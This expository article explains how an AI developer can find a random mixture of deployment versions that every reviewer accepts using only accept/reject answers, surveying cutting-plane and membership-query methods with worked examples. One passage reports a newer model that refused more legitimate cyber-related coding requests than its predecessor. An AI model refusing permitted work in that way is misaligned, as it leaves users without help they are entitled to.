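# Finding a mixture of AI deployment policies that every stakeholder accepts, from accept/reject answers alone

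## Mixing versions of an AI system to satisfy several reviewers

Before a developer releases an AI system, several parties may have to approve it, such as an internal safety team, a regulator, or a large customer that runs its own tests. The developer often has more than one candidate version, and each may fail at least one review. The developer can instead deploy a mixture, which sends each incoming request to a version chosen at random, with probabilities fixed in advance. Companies already split traffic this way for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by serving them to different users at the same time. A mixture can pass every review even when no single version does. Finding one can be hard because reviewers may be unwilling or unable to disclose their full criteria. The problem is to find an acceptable mixture, or prove that none exists, by proposing mixtures and hearing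 only "accept" or "reject".

*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while the lenient version gives a harmful reply to 1% and refuses 2%. A safety team rejects the lenient version because it tolerates at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital rejects the strict version because it tolerates at most 9% refusals.

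Now let the developer send a share $p$ of the conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient version. In percent, the two rates become

$$\text{harmful replies: } 0.2p + 1(1-p) = 1 - 0.8p, \qquad \text{refusals: } 12p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 10p.$$

The first rate is at most 0.5% when $p$ is at least 0.625, and the second is at most 9% when $p$ is at most 0.7. Any mixture that sends between 62.5% and 70% of conversations to the strict version therefore satisfies both parties. For example, if two thirds go to the strict version, the rates are about 0.47% and 8.7%.

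Out of 30,000 risky prompts, 20,000 go to the strict version and produce about 40 harmful replies, while 10,000 go to the lenient version and produce about 100. The total is about 140, or 0.47%. This calculation requires random routing, so that each version receives the same blend of requests on which the developer measured its rates. If the most dangerous prompts went mainly to the lenient version, the weighted average would be too low. A risky prompt sent to the lenient version still has a 1% chance of a harmful reply, because mixing does not improve either version. The mixture passes because both limits apply to averages over all the traffic. A safety team that objected to any user getting the lenient version would reject it.

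The chatbot's figures are invented, but developers do face this kind of trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports tests of cyber-related requests to Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The new model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more of the legitimate requests it should have helped with.

### The average-score rule

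The general form of the problem comes from Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*. A version is one candidate deployment policy on the developer's menu, and the menu holds $m$ of them. A mixture is a list of probabilities $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$, one per version, none of them negative and all of them together summing to one. Deploying a single version is the special case in which one probability is 1 and the others are 0. A stakeholder is a party whose acceptance the developer needs, and there are $n$ of these. (The research papers speak of alternatives, lotteries and agents.)

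Each stakeholder $i$ has a score $u_{ij}$ for each version $j$, between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Each also has a bar $\tau_i$, the lowest average score that this stakeholder will accept. Stakeholder $i$ accepts the mixture $x$ if and only if

$$u_{i1}x_1 + u_{i2}x_2 + \dots + u_{im}x_m \;\ge\; \tau_i .$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's average score, weighted by each version's share of the traffic. An upper limit on the rate of a bad outcome fits the rule if the score is one minus that rate. In the chatbot example, the safety team scores the strict version 0.998 and the lenient version 0.99, and its bar is 0.995. The hospital scores them 0.88 and 0.98, and its bar is 0.91.

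For requirements on average rates, the averaging rule follows from arithmetic, because a mixture's rate is the weighted average of its versions' rates. For stakeholders who go by judgement, Choo and colleagues rely on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Under that theory, a person whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they score every outcome and compare gambles by their average scores. Such a person may still dislike risk. As Teh and Goldberg point out, a strong aversion to rare disasters can lower the score of a version that sometimes causes them. The rule requires only that the stakeholder judge the developer's random choice among versions by its average score.

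Each stakeholder's scores and bar are on a private scale, and nothing in the model depends on comparing one stakeholder's points with another's. Adding the same constant to all of a stakeholder's scores and to the bar, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of the answers. For example, a stakeholder with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and a bar of 0.6 gives the same answers as one with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a bar of 0.5.

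### Acceptance regions as pieces of a triangle

With two versions, every mixture is a point on a line segment, and the chatbot problem is to find the stretch between 62.5% and 70%. With three versions, the mixtures fill a triangle. Each corner is one version deployed alone, each side holds the mixtures of two versions, and the closer a point is to a corner, the larger that version's share. Four versions give a tetrahedron. These shapes are all called simplexes.

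A stakeholder's acceptance region is the set of all mixtures that the stakeholder accepts. Under the average-score rule, the score changes at a constant rate along the straight line from any mixture $x$ to any other mixture $y$. At a fraction $t$ of the way, it is $(1-t)$ times the score of $x$ plus $t$ times the score of $y$. The mixtures that score exactly at the bar therefore lie on a straight line across the triangle, or on a flat plane across the tetrahedron. The stakeholder accepts the mixtures on that boundary and on one side of it, and refuses the rest.

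The same calculation shows that acceptance regions are convex. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a ring. If $x$ and $y$ both reach the bar, so does every blend of them, because a weighted average of two numbers that are at least $\tau_i$ is itself at least $\tau_i$. The overlap of convex sets is also convex, so the mixtures that all stakeholders accept, if there are any, form one connected piece without holes or dents, which makes an efficient search conceivable.

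A stakeholder who rejects every version on its own will also reject every mixture, because their average score for a mixture cannot exceed their score for the best version in it. Mixing therefore helps only when each stakeholder accepts at least one version but no single version is acceptable to all of them.

Choo and colleagues give a small example with three versions and three stakeholders. The last column of the table shows how each stakeholder judges the mixture that sends 25% of requests to version 1, 60% to version 2 and 15% to version 3.

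| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Bar | Mixture (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single version is acceptable to all three stakeholders. Stakeholders 2 and 3 reject version 1, stakeholder 3 rejects version 2, and stakeholders 1 and 2 reject version 3. The mixture is acceptable to all three. Stakeholder 1's score for it is $0.25 \times 1.0 + 0.60 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.64$, above the bar of 0.6. The slack, which is the amount by which a score exceeds the bar, is small for every stakeholder, at 0.04, 0.025 and 0.02 respectively.

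Because the three shares sum to one, each stakeholder's condition can be put more simply:

- Stakeholder 1 accepts when version 1 has at least as large a share as version 3.
- Stakeholder 2 accepts when three times the share of version 2 is at least five times the share of version 1 plus twice the share of version 3.
- Stakeholder 3 accepts when version 3 has a share of at least 12.5%.

Each condition cuts the triangle along one straight line, and the three acceptance regions overlap in a much smaller triangle. Its corners are the mixtures (0.125, 0.75, 0.125), (0.297, 0.578, 0.125) and (0.231, 0.538, 0.231), rounded to three places. Every mixture in this smaller triangle uses all three versions, so no mixture of only two would have passed. The smaller triangle covers about 1.8% of the whole triangle, so a developer who proposed mixtures uniformly at random would need 55 attempts on average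 to find one that all the reviewers accept.

### What the developer has to produce, and at what cost

The developer sees none of the numbers in the table. A customer may keep its test data private, a regulator's standard may exist only as legal text, and a safety team may be unable to put its limits into figures. Each of them can still say whether a concrete proposal passes. An accept/reject query presents one proposed mixture to one stakeholder, who accepts or rejects it without giving a reason or indicating how close the decision was. In the model, every answer is correct. In a companion paper, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) consider this assumption most appropriate where an automated test with a fixed pass mark makes the decision. They treat it as an idealisation for human reviewers, who may be unsure near their own limits.

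A search method can end by either outputting a mixture that every stakeholder accepts or proving that no such mixture exists. Choo and colleagues require the result to be correct in every case that fits the model. Some of their methods make random choices, but these affect only the number of questions needed, not whether the result is correct.

The second outcome can arise with only two versions. Suppose one stakeholder insists that version 1 handle at least 60% of requests, and another insists on at least 60% for version 2. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but meeting both would require 120% of the traffic. A developer who knows that no mixture can satisfy both stakeholders can stop looking for one and change the set of versions, for example by adding a safeguard to one of them or building a safer operating mode. Failing to find an acceptable mixture would not justify that step, since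 in the three-version example a long run of refusals could occur even if there is a good mixture somewhere in the small triangle.

The developer can also confirm that a mixture is acceptable to everyone more easily than that no such mixture exists. Checking a mixture takes $n$ questions, one per stakeholder. To rule out all mixtures, the developer must exclude infinitely many of them using finitely many answers, which is possible only because the average-score rule restricts the shape of the acceptance regions.

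The measure of efficiency is the number of questions, counted separately for each stakeholder, so showing one mixture to ten stakeholders counts as ten questions. An answer may require a full evaluation run or a round of human review. The computer time needed to choose the next question matters little by comparison, and Choo and colleagues treat it as secondary. The number of questions matters more as the number of stakeholders grows. A developer could perhaps question five internal reviewers at length, but not thousands of customers.

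### Origins of the problem

The idea of judging outcomes by a minimum standard is much older than its application to AI. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations classical economics attributes to them. He proposed a simpler scheme in which an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might set an acceptable price and judge each offer against it. For a group decision, an outcome is satisfactory only if it meets every member's minimum. Simon noted that such a minimum can be added to a planning problem as a linear inequality, which is also the form of the average-score rule. He also noted that a solution is not guaranteed, and that a person who finds none may look for more options.

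Yes/no questions have been studied separately in the theory of machine learning. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) examines how a learner can identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. One type of question, the membership query, asks whether a given item belongs to the set, and the answer gives one bit of information. An accept/reject query is a membership query about a stakeholder's acceptance region. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) connects this theory to auctions in which bidders compete for bundles of goods. The auctioneer can question several bidders separately to look for a good division of the goods, and doesn't have to learn everything about any one bidder's preferences.

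*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, which appeared in April 2026 and at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, brought these strands together and posed the problem for AI release gates, where one failed check can block a deployment. Once the scores and bars are known, finding a common mixture is routine linear programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with linear inequalities. The new difficulty is that stakeholders answer only "accept" or "reject". Standard search methods in optimisation need each refused point to come with a cut, a linear inequality that the refused mixture breaks and every acceptable mixture satisfies, and a "reject" doesn't provide one.

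## What cutting-plane methods guarantee, and how much a refusal must say

A cutting-plane method looks for a point in an unknown convex set by shrinking the region in which that set could lie. For the developer, the unknown set holds the mixtures that every stakeholder accepts, and the region at the start is the whole simplex. Suppose for now that every refusal comes with a cut. Each round then has three steps:

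1. The developer proposes the mixture at the centre of the remaining region.
2. If every stakeholder accepts it, the search ends. Otherwise an objector supplies a cut.
3. The developer discards every mixture that breaks the cut and finds the centre of what is left.

The search never discards an acceptable mixture, because acceptable mixtures satisfy every cut. Proposals should be near the centre of the region, because a cut is only guaranteed to exclude the refused mixture. If that mixture is near a corner of the triangle, the cut might remove only that corner, but a cut that excludes the centre always removes a large part of the region.

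With two versions, the region is a line segment and the method is bisection. In the chatbot example, the developer first proposes sending 50% of conversations to the strict version. The safety team refuses, and its cut removes every share up to 50%. The developer then proposes 75%, which the hospital refuses, and then 62.5%, which both accept because it gives 0.5% harmful replies and 8.25% chatbot refusals.

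The example with three versions and three stakeholders also takes three proposals. Suppose each objector reveals its scores for the three versions but keeps its bar private. The bar must be above the refused mixture's score, so any acceptable mixture must score higher with that stakeholder than the refused one did. This inequality is the weakest possible cut, because its boundary runs through the refused mixture.

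| Round | Proposed mixture | Objector | Share of the triangle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | Stakeholder 2 (score 0.567, bar 0.7) | 46.9% |
| 2 | (0.181, 0.531, 0.289) | Stakeholder 1 (score 0.557, bar 0.6) | 24.8% |
| 3 | (0.255, 0.607, 0.138) | None | – |

If objectors also revealed their bars, each could object only once, because all later proposals would satisfy that stakeholder's condition. Three stakeholders could then cause at most three refusals. In this example they would cause exactly three, one more than with the weaker cuts, but only because of where the centres happen to fall. With thousands of stakeholders, a limit of one refusal each would be of little use, and the standard guarantee is based on volume instead.

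### Why few refusals are possible

The centre of a region here is its centre of gravity, the point at which a flat plate of that shape would balance. In a triangle, the least effective cut through this point runs parallel to one side and removes the opposite corner. The removed piece is a triangle with two thirds of the original height, so it has 4/9 of the area, and 5/9 survives. The same cut through a cone in $d$ dimensions removes a fraction $(d/(d+1))^d$ of the volume, which falls towards $1/e$, about 37%, as $d$ grows. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region removes at least this fraction, so at most $1 - 1/e$ of the volume, about 63%, survives.

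After $k$ refusals at most $0.632^k$ of the triangle is left. The acceptable mixtures all survive, and in the three-version example they fill about 1.8% of the triangle. Eight refusals could leave as much as 2.5%, but nine would leave at most 1.6%, which is too little to hold them. At most eight refusals can therefore come before an accepted proposal. (The sharper two-dimensional figure of 5/9 brings the limit down to six.)

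The developer doesn't know the acceptable area in advance, but an assumption about slack can take its place. Suppose some mixture $x$ clears every stakeholder's bar by at least $s$. If the developer diverts a share $s$ of the traffic from $x$ to any other mixture, no stakeholder's score falls by more than $s$, so everyone still accepts. The acceptable set therefore contains a copy of the whole simplex shrunk to a fraction $s$ of its size. That copy has $s^d$ of the volume, where $d = m - 1$ is the number of shares the developer can choose freely, the last one being whatever is left over. The search must succeed before the remaining volume drops below this level, so the number of refusals $k$ satisfies

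$$k \;\le\; \frac{d\,\ln(1/s)}{0.459} \;\approx\; 2.2\, d \ln(1/s).$$

With ten versions and a slack of 0.01, there can be at most 90 refusals, and halving the slack adds only about 14. This bound holds only if every refusal comes with a cut. Each round can also take up to $n$ questions, because the developer may have to ask every stakeholder before finding one who objects.

Optimisation papers usually state such bounds in terms of two radii. *A Simple Method for Convex Optimization in the Oracle Model* (Dadush, Hojny and colleagues, 2020) defines $R$ as the radius of a ball that is sure to contain the set, and $r$ as the radius of a ball that fits inside it. For mixtures we can take $R = 1$, since the simplex always fits in a ball of radius 1. But $r$ is unknown, because it measures how much room the acceptable mixtures have in every direction. The large ball has $(R/r)^d$ times the volume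 of the small one, so the same calculation gives at most about $2.2\,d \ln(R/r)$ refusals.

### The ellipsoid method and its successors

The centre of gravity is hard to compute when the region has many dimensions and many faces. For this reason, *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, calls the method not implementable, though optimal in the order of its query count. A random walk inside the region can estimate the centre instead. According to *Minimizing Convex Functions with Rational Minimizers* (2020), at most $(2/3)^T$ of the volume then remains after $T$ cuts, with high probability. In the three-version example, the limit would rise from eight refusals to nine.

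The ellipsoid method, which David Yudin, Arkadi Nemirovski and Naum Shor developed in the 1970s, avoids the problem by keeping a simpler region. The developer encloses the simplex in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose centre is known at once. After each cut, the developer replaces the surviving half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. If the new centre has a negative share, it is not a mixture, and the developer can cut it away without asking anyone. Each replacement restores some of the volume the cut removed, so the volume falls only by a factor of $e^{1/(2d)}$ per cut.

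About 78% of the volume therefore remains after a cut in two dimensions, and about 95% in ten. The number of cuts grows as $d^2 \ln(R/r)$. For the three-version example, the limit is 19 refusals if the search starts from the smallest ellipse around the triangle. For ten versions and a slack of 0.01, the limit is nearly 970, compared with 90 for the centre-of-gravity method.

Later methods combined a low number of cuts with manageable computation. Pravin Vaidya's 1989 method keeps a representative selection of past cuts instead of a single ellipsoid. These cuts determine an ellipsoid around each point in the remaining region that fits inside the region, and the method proposes the point whose ellipsoid is largest. *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives a faster way to track how much each past cut matters, which had been the slowest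 part of the calculation. It also compares the main methods. In the table below, $\kappa$ stands for $dR/r$, and each entry gives the rate of growth without constant factors.

| Method | Year | Cuts needed | Computing time, apart from obtaining cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 1979 | $d^2 \log \kappa$ | $d^4 \log \kappa$ |
| Volumetric centre (Vaidya) | 1989 | $d \log \kappa$ | $d^{3.37} \log \kappa$ |
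| Random walk | 2004 | $d \log \kappa$ | $d^7 \log \kappa$ |
| Lee, Sidford and Wong | 2015 | $d \log \kappa$ | $d^3 \log^3 \kappa$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2020 | $d \log \kappa$ | $d^3 \log \kappa$ |

No method since Vaidya's has reduced the number of cuts, and none can by more than a constant factor, because Nemirovski and Yudin proved a matching lower bound in 1983. In a simple version of the argument, an opponent answers the proposals so as to prolong the search. The opponent starts with a box of half-width $R$ and answers each proposal inside it with a cut straight across one side, keeping the larger part. The opponent takes the $d$ directions in turn, so $d$ cuts at most halve every side. Until about $d \log_2(R/r)$ cuts have been made, a ball of radius $r$ still fits in the box, so the searcher has found no acceptable mixture and cannot rule out an acceptable ball of that size.

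The advances of 2015 and 2020 matter little to the developer because they reduce computing time, not the number of questions. The size of the menu matters more. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) points out that even the best cutting-plane method needs a number of rounds proportional to $d$, and recommends these methods mainly when the aim is high accuracy. The bound for the method of Dadush and colleagues has no separate factor for the dimension, but it grows with the square of $R/r$ instead of its logarithm, so halving $r$ quadruples it. All these figures are for the worst case. On a set of test problems, their method compared favourably in number of rounds with two established cutting-plane methods, one of which has a far better worst-case guarantee.

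### What an "empty" result means

If the search runs past its limit without an acceptance, the remaining region has less volume than a ball of radius $r$. The developer can then stop, knowing that the acceptable mixtures contain no ball of that radius, though a thinner acceptable set may still exist. Jiang and colleagues define the problem as finding a point in the set or proving that the set contains no ball of a given radius. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) relies on the same guarantee and, before the search begins, calculates the radius from the required accuracy.

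Suppose one stakeholder wants version 1 to handle at least 60% of requests, and another wants it to handle at most 60%. Exactly one mixture satisfies both. Bisection proposes 50%, 75%, 62.5%, 56.25%, 59.375% and so on, converging on 60% without reaching it. If the second stakeholder's limit were 59.9999% instead, no mixture would satisfy both, yet the first dozen or more answers would be identical. In both cases, the volume test correctly shows that no acceptable stretch of the chosen length exists.

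The slack argument shows that a mixture with slack $s$ is always surrounded by a region of acceptable mixtures, so a small enough remaining volume rules out every mixture with at least that much slack. That will be enough for some developers, who might not want to deploy a mixture that would fail after a tiny shift in traffic anyway. But Choo and colleagues require the correct answer in every case, including when only one mixture is acceptable, and the volume test cannot provide it.

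Every method needs some further assumption to give exact answers. In *On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* (2026; preliminary version 2022), Dadush, Végh and Zambelli prove that no limit on the number of queries for exact optimisation can depend on the dimension alone. Exact optimisation means finding the best point in a region, which for a developer might be the acceptable mixture with the largest share of the cheapest version. The result holds even if every refusal comes with a complete condition that the proposal breaks.

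The proof needs only two dimensions. A searcher looks for the rightmost point of a region in the corner between a horizontal and a vertical axis, and an opponent bounds the region with a sloping line. Whenever the searcher proposes a point that earlier answers have not settled, the opponent adds a steeper line that excludes it and meets the horizontal axis a little further to the left. The opponent can do this any number of times before fixing the region, so no number of queries set in advance is enough. But each new line is another condition, so the construction needs more and more stakeholders. If a fixed group of $n$ stakeholders disclosed a complete condition with each refusal, the developer would know all their conditions after $n$ refusals.

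Finding any acceptable mixture at all faces a similar obstacle when refusals give only weak cuts. The lower bound of $d \log(R/r)$ grows without limit as $r$ shrinks, and in the 60% example two stakeholders are enough to make bisection run forever.

A limit on how finely the conditions can differ makes exact answers possible. Dadush and colleagues express this limit through a number $\delta$, which is small when some of the boundaries are nearly parallel or otherwise close to redundant. Their method finds a feasible point, or proves that there is none, using on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\delta)$ queries, without knowing $\delta$ or $R$ in advance. When every coefficient is a whole number no larger than $B$, it needs at most on the order of $d^3 \log(dB)$ queries. Choo and colleagues assume that all scores and bars lie on a grid with step size $\varepsilon$, which they call the precision. Dividing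 them by $\varepsilon$ gives whole numbers no larger than $1/\varepsilon$, so this assumption provides such a limit.

### Refusals with a name but no cut

Real reviewers rarely answer with an inequality. Bei, Chen and Zhang (2013), in *Solving Linear Programming with Constraints Unknown*, asked how much less information a refusal can contain before the search becomes impractical. In their model, the searcher proposes a point and learns either that it satisfies every hidden condition or which condition it breaks, but never what that condition requires. One of their motivating examples is setting the power of many transmitters in a mobile network, where engineers can observe which receivers suffer interference but often cannot measure the channel properties that cause it.

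Bei and colleagues note that the problem becomes easy if the searcher learns every objector's name each time. The developer learns this whenever the stakeholders answer separately. The developer can then work out where a stakeholder's boundary lies from that stakeholder's answers to many mixtures, and so recover the missing cut.

The problem remains tractable if the searcher learns only one objector's name, provided it is always the objector whose condition is most violated, meaning the one whose acceptance region is furthest from the proposed mixture. This distance is between mixtures, so nobody has to compare one stakeholder's scores with another's. Bei and colleagues prove that the number of steps then grows only polynomially, as long as the conditions avoid certain coincidences that a small random change would remove.

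Their method applies the ellipsoid idea to the hidden conditions instead of the mixtures. With $n$ stakeholders and $m$ versions, $nm$ numbers describe all the conditions, or nine in the three-version example. The developer guesses all nine and proposes a mixture that would satisfy the guessed conditions. If stakeholder 2 objects, the mixture violates that stakeholder's true condition even though it satisfies the guessed one. Because the mixture is known, this violation is a linear inequality in the unknown numbers. The inequality separates the true conditions from the guess, which gives the developer a cut in the nine-dimensional space of conditions instead of the two-dimensional space of mixtures.

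This fails when no mixture satisfies the guessed conditions, because the developer then has nothing to propose. But the reply also identifies the most violated condition, so the developer can check the guess by testing mixtures on either side of a line where the most violated condition should change. A mismatch yields a new cut. If everything matches, the developer can recover the conditions that matter most at one well-chosen point, and these either yield another cut or prove that no acceptable mixture exists.

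Now suppose the reply names any one of the objectors, with no rule about which. The name still has some value under the average-score rule. If a stakeholder refuses two mixtures, that stakeholder also refuses every mixture on the line between them, since a weighted average of two scores below the bar is also below the bar. The developer can therefore rule out all blends of the mixtures that a given stakeholder is known to have refused. These blends form one convex region per stakeholder, and any acceptable mixture must lie outside all of these regions.

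With $n$ stakeholders there can be as many as $\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$ of these gaps, a bound for which Bei and colleagues give a new proof. For 21 stakeholders and 11 versions, so that $d = 10$, the bound is 1,048,576. Their search method must track the gaps, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of versions, though it is polynomial for a menu of fixed size.

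Bei and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the exponential growth. Even if a method makes random choices, the number of proposals it needs grows at least as fast as $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$. In a hard case, all stakeholders but one together accept a flat-sided region with a great many corners, and the last stakeholder accepts only a sliver of it at one corner. The last stakeholder objects to any proposal in the rest of the region, but the objection does not reveal which corner is right, so the developer has to try the corners one by one. With a menu of 11 versions, 20 stakeholders can produce a region with 4,004 corners. When one more stakeholder determines the right corner, the worst case takes at least 4,003 proposals.

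In the model, the developer cannot ask the last stakeholder about mixtures outside the gem. At least one other stakeholder objects to each of these mixtures, and the reply can always name that stakeholder instead. If the developer could ask the last stakeholder directly, it could escape this trap, because that stakeholder's acceptance region outside the gem may be large and easy to locate.

Bei and colleagues trace the difficulty to cases in which no solution exists. When there are no more conditions than variables, a solution almost always exists, and they show that the search is efficient even if the reply names an arbitrary objector. A developer with few stakeholders can't assume this result applies, because the shares of a mixture cannot be negative, so two or three stakeholders with incompatible demands are enough to leave no solution.

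They also show why precision matters for replies of this kind. Suppose one condition requires a number to be greater than 0, and another requires it to be less than some bound. If the bound is 0, no number meets both conditions. If the bound is a tiny positive amount, some numbers do. In both cases, the searcher is told that a negative proposal breaks the first condition and that a positive proposal, unless it is itself tiny, breaks the second. Without a limit on how small the positive amount can be, the searcher can never declare the problem impossible.

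### A joint "no"

A committee may issue a single verdict without disclosing who objected. A joint "yes" is still just as useful, but a joint "no" rules out almost nothing beyond the refused mixture. If the committee refuses two mixtures, we can no longer infer that it would refuse a blend of them, because a different stakeholder may have objected to each. In the chatbot example, a committee of the safety team and the hospital would refuse the lenient version alone and the strict version alone, yet approve a mixture of the two.

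A family of cases from Choo and colleagues shows how much harder this makes the search. Each case starts with a mixture $t$ whose shares are all positive multiples of $\varepsilon$. Each version has one stakeholder, who scores it 1 and every other version 0, and whose bar is the share that $t$ gives it. With three versions, for example, stakeholder 1 might insist on at least 20% for version 1, stakeholder 2 on at least 50% for version 2, and stakeholder 3 on at least 30% for version 3. The demands add up to exactly 100%, so $t$ is the only acceptable mixture.

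The number of such mixtures is $\binom{1/\varepsilon - 1}{m - 1}$. With three versions, there are 36 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 4,851 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With five versions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are 3,764,376. A committee that gives joint verdicts refuses every mixture except $t$, on or off the grid, so each "no" eliminates at most one candidate. In the worst case the developer has to propose every candidate, even the last, because it is possible that no mixture is acceptable. Trying the candidates in random order still takes about half as many proposals on average.

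Joint verdicts can require many proposals even when more than one mixture is acceptable. Suppose five stakeholders make the same kind of demands in whole percentages, but the demands add up to 99%, so the developer can assign the last 1% freely. The acceptable mixtures then form a small copy of the simplex, which could lie in any of 4,421,275 positions. A single proposal can fall in at most five of these copies, so finding an acceptable mixture from joint verdicts alone still takes at least 884,255 proposals in the worst case. If every refusal came with a cut, the centre-of-gravity method would find an acceptable mixture after at most 40 refusals.

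Separate answers eliminate most of these questions even without cuts. In the family with three versions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a developer who knows that the demands have this form can finish in 14 questions: seven to find stakeholder 1's minimum share by bisection, and seven to find stakeholder 2's. The third share follows because the total is 100%. Choo and colleagues use the same family to prove a lower bound for separate questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so telling 4,851 candidates apart takes at least 13 questions. A developer who can influence how a review works should therefore ask for each stakeholder's own verdict on each proposal.

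## Recovering one stakeholder's boundary from yes/no answers

When stakeholders answer separately, the developer can ask one of them about many mixtures and work out a cut from the answers. One refusal is not enough. In the three-version example, stakeholder 2 refuses the mixture that gives each version a third of the traffic. Infinitely many lines run through that point of the triangle, and the acceptance region could lie on either side of any of them, so the developer can't tell whether to give version 2 more traffic or less.

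An accepted mixture helps show in which direction the refused mixtures lie. If the stakeholder accepts a mixture $a$ and refuses a mixture $x$, they must also refuse every mixture beyond $x$ on the straight line from $a$ through $x$. Otherwise $x$ would lie between two acceptable mixtures, and convexity would make it acceptable too. This rules out only a ray, which has no volume. If the stakeholder also accepts every mixture close to $a$, the rays from those mixtures through $x$ fan out beyond $x$ into a cone, which does have volume. General methods for finding cuts depend on the mixtures around an accepted point also being accepted.

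### The general method and its starting point

In a 1988 book, Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver studied five kinds of question about an unknown convex set. One is the membership query, and another returns a cut whenever a point lies outside the set. They proved that answers to any one kind can be used to answer the other four, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the dimension. The proof requires a known point with room around it. Given such a point, yes/no answers are enough in principle, but Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017), in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, estimate that finding the best point of a set this way takes at least $d^{10}$ membership queries, or about 3.5 billion for ten versions, where $d = 9$. Later methods based on random walks reduced this to $d^{4.5}$, and Lee and colleagues reduced it to $d^2$, apart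 from logarithmic factors. Their method uses about $d$ queries for each cut and needs about $d$ cuts.

To find a cut for a refused mixture $x$, their method starts from a base, a mixture known to be acceptable along with everything within a distance $r$ of it:

1. The developer moves from the base straight towards $x$ and uses bisection to find where the answers change from "accept" to "reject".
2. The developer repeats the search from starting points slightly to either side of the base, always moving parallel to the first line.
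3. The differences between the distances show how the boundary tilts in each direction. A flat surface with the same tilt, placed at $x$, is the cut.

The room around the base limits how steeply the boundary can tilt, so small errors in the distances have a limited effect. The boundary may still have a sharp edge, where the tilt changes abruptly. The method shifts the base by a small random amount, which will probably avoid such an edge because a convex boundary is almost flat near most of its points. The resulting cut is approximate and has a small chance of being wrong.

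Van Apeldoorn, Gilyén and colleagues (2018), in *Convex optimization using quantum oracles*, simplify this method and prove that no classical method can use fewer than on the order of $d$ membership queries per cut. They construct a family of convex sets whose number grows exponentially with $d$, such that a cut at one fixed point reveals which set it came from. Each yes/no answer supplies at most one bit, so the searcher needs a number of answers proportional to $d$. (A quantum computer could avoid this limit by querying many points in superposition, which is no help with a human reviewer.)

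The guarantee also requires very precise answers. Suppose there are ten versions, the base has a tenth of the radius of the ball that encloses the acceptance region, and the cut must be accurate to 0.01 with a 10% chance of failure. Under van Apeldoorn and colleagues' formula, the stakeholder may answer wrongly only about mixtures within roughly $2 \times 10^{-15}$ of the boundary. Each cut then takes 16 boundary searches of about 46 questions each, or more than 700 questions per cut.

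The need for a base is a more fundamental obstacle. In an example from van Apeldoorn and colleagues, the unknown set is a box in which each of $d$ coordinates lies either between −0.5 and 0 or between 0.5 and 1. There are $2^d$ such boxes, and no two overlap, so each refusal rules out at most one. With 20 coordinates there are 1,048,576 boxes, and the searcher may have to try nearly all of them. Each box has plenty of room inside, but the searcher doesn't know which one is right. If every refusal came with a cut, the centre-of-gravity method would find the box after at most 47 refusals.

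The developer can look for a starting point in each stakeholder's own acceptance region, since a point in the shared region is what the search is meant to find. Under the average-score rule, a stakeholder who rejects each version on its own also rejects every mixture, so the developer only has to ask about the $m$ versions one by one. Either the stakeholder accepts one of them, which gives the developer a starting point, or no mixture can satisfy this stakeholder. Convexity alone would not be enough, because a stakeholder whose acceptance region was a small disc in the middle of the triangle would reject all three corners.

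An accepted corner still doesn't have mixtures on every side, because it is at the edge of the simplex. But the average-score rule also makes the boundary flat, so the developer can locate the boundary exactly from a few points without estimating its tilt.

### Finding the boundary from turning points

Choo and colleagues call their procedure LearnHyperplane, after the mathematical term for a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. It has four steps:

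1. Ask the stakeholder about each of the $m$ versions alone. If the stakeholder accepts all of them, every mixture is acceptable. If the stakeholder rejects all of them, no mixture is. In both cases the procedure stops.
2. Choose one rejected version $r$. For each accepted version, find the turning point on the edge between $r$ and that version.
3. Choose an accepted version $a$ whose turning point in step 2 was below 1, which means that it scores above the bar. Find the turning point on the edge between $a$ and each of the other rejected versions.
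4. Compute the inequality whose boundary passes through all the turning points.

An edge holds the mixtures of just two versions. As the share of the accepted version grows from 0 to 1, the average score rises at a constant rate from below the bar to the bar or above it, so the answer changes exactly once. If $k$ is the rejected version and $j$ the accepted one, the turning point is the share of $j$ at which the score equals the bar:

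$$\alpha_{kj} = \frac{\tau - u_k}{u_j - u_k}.$$

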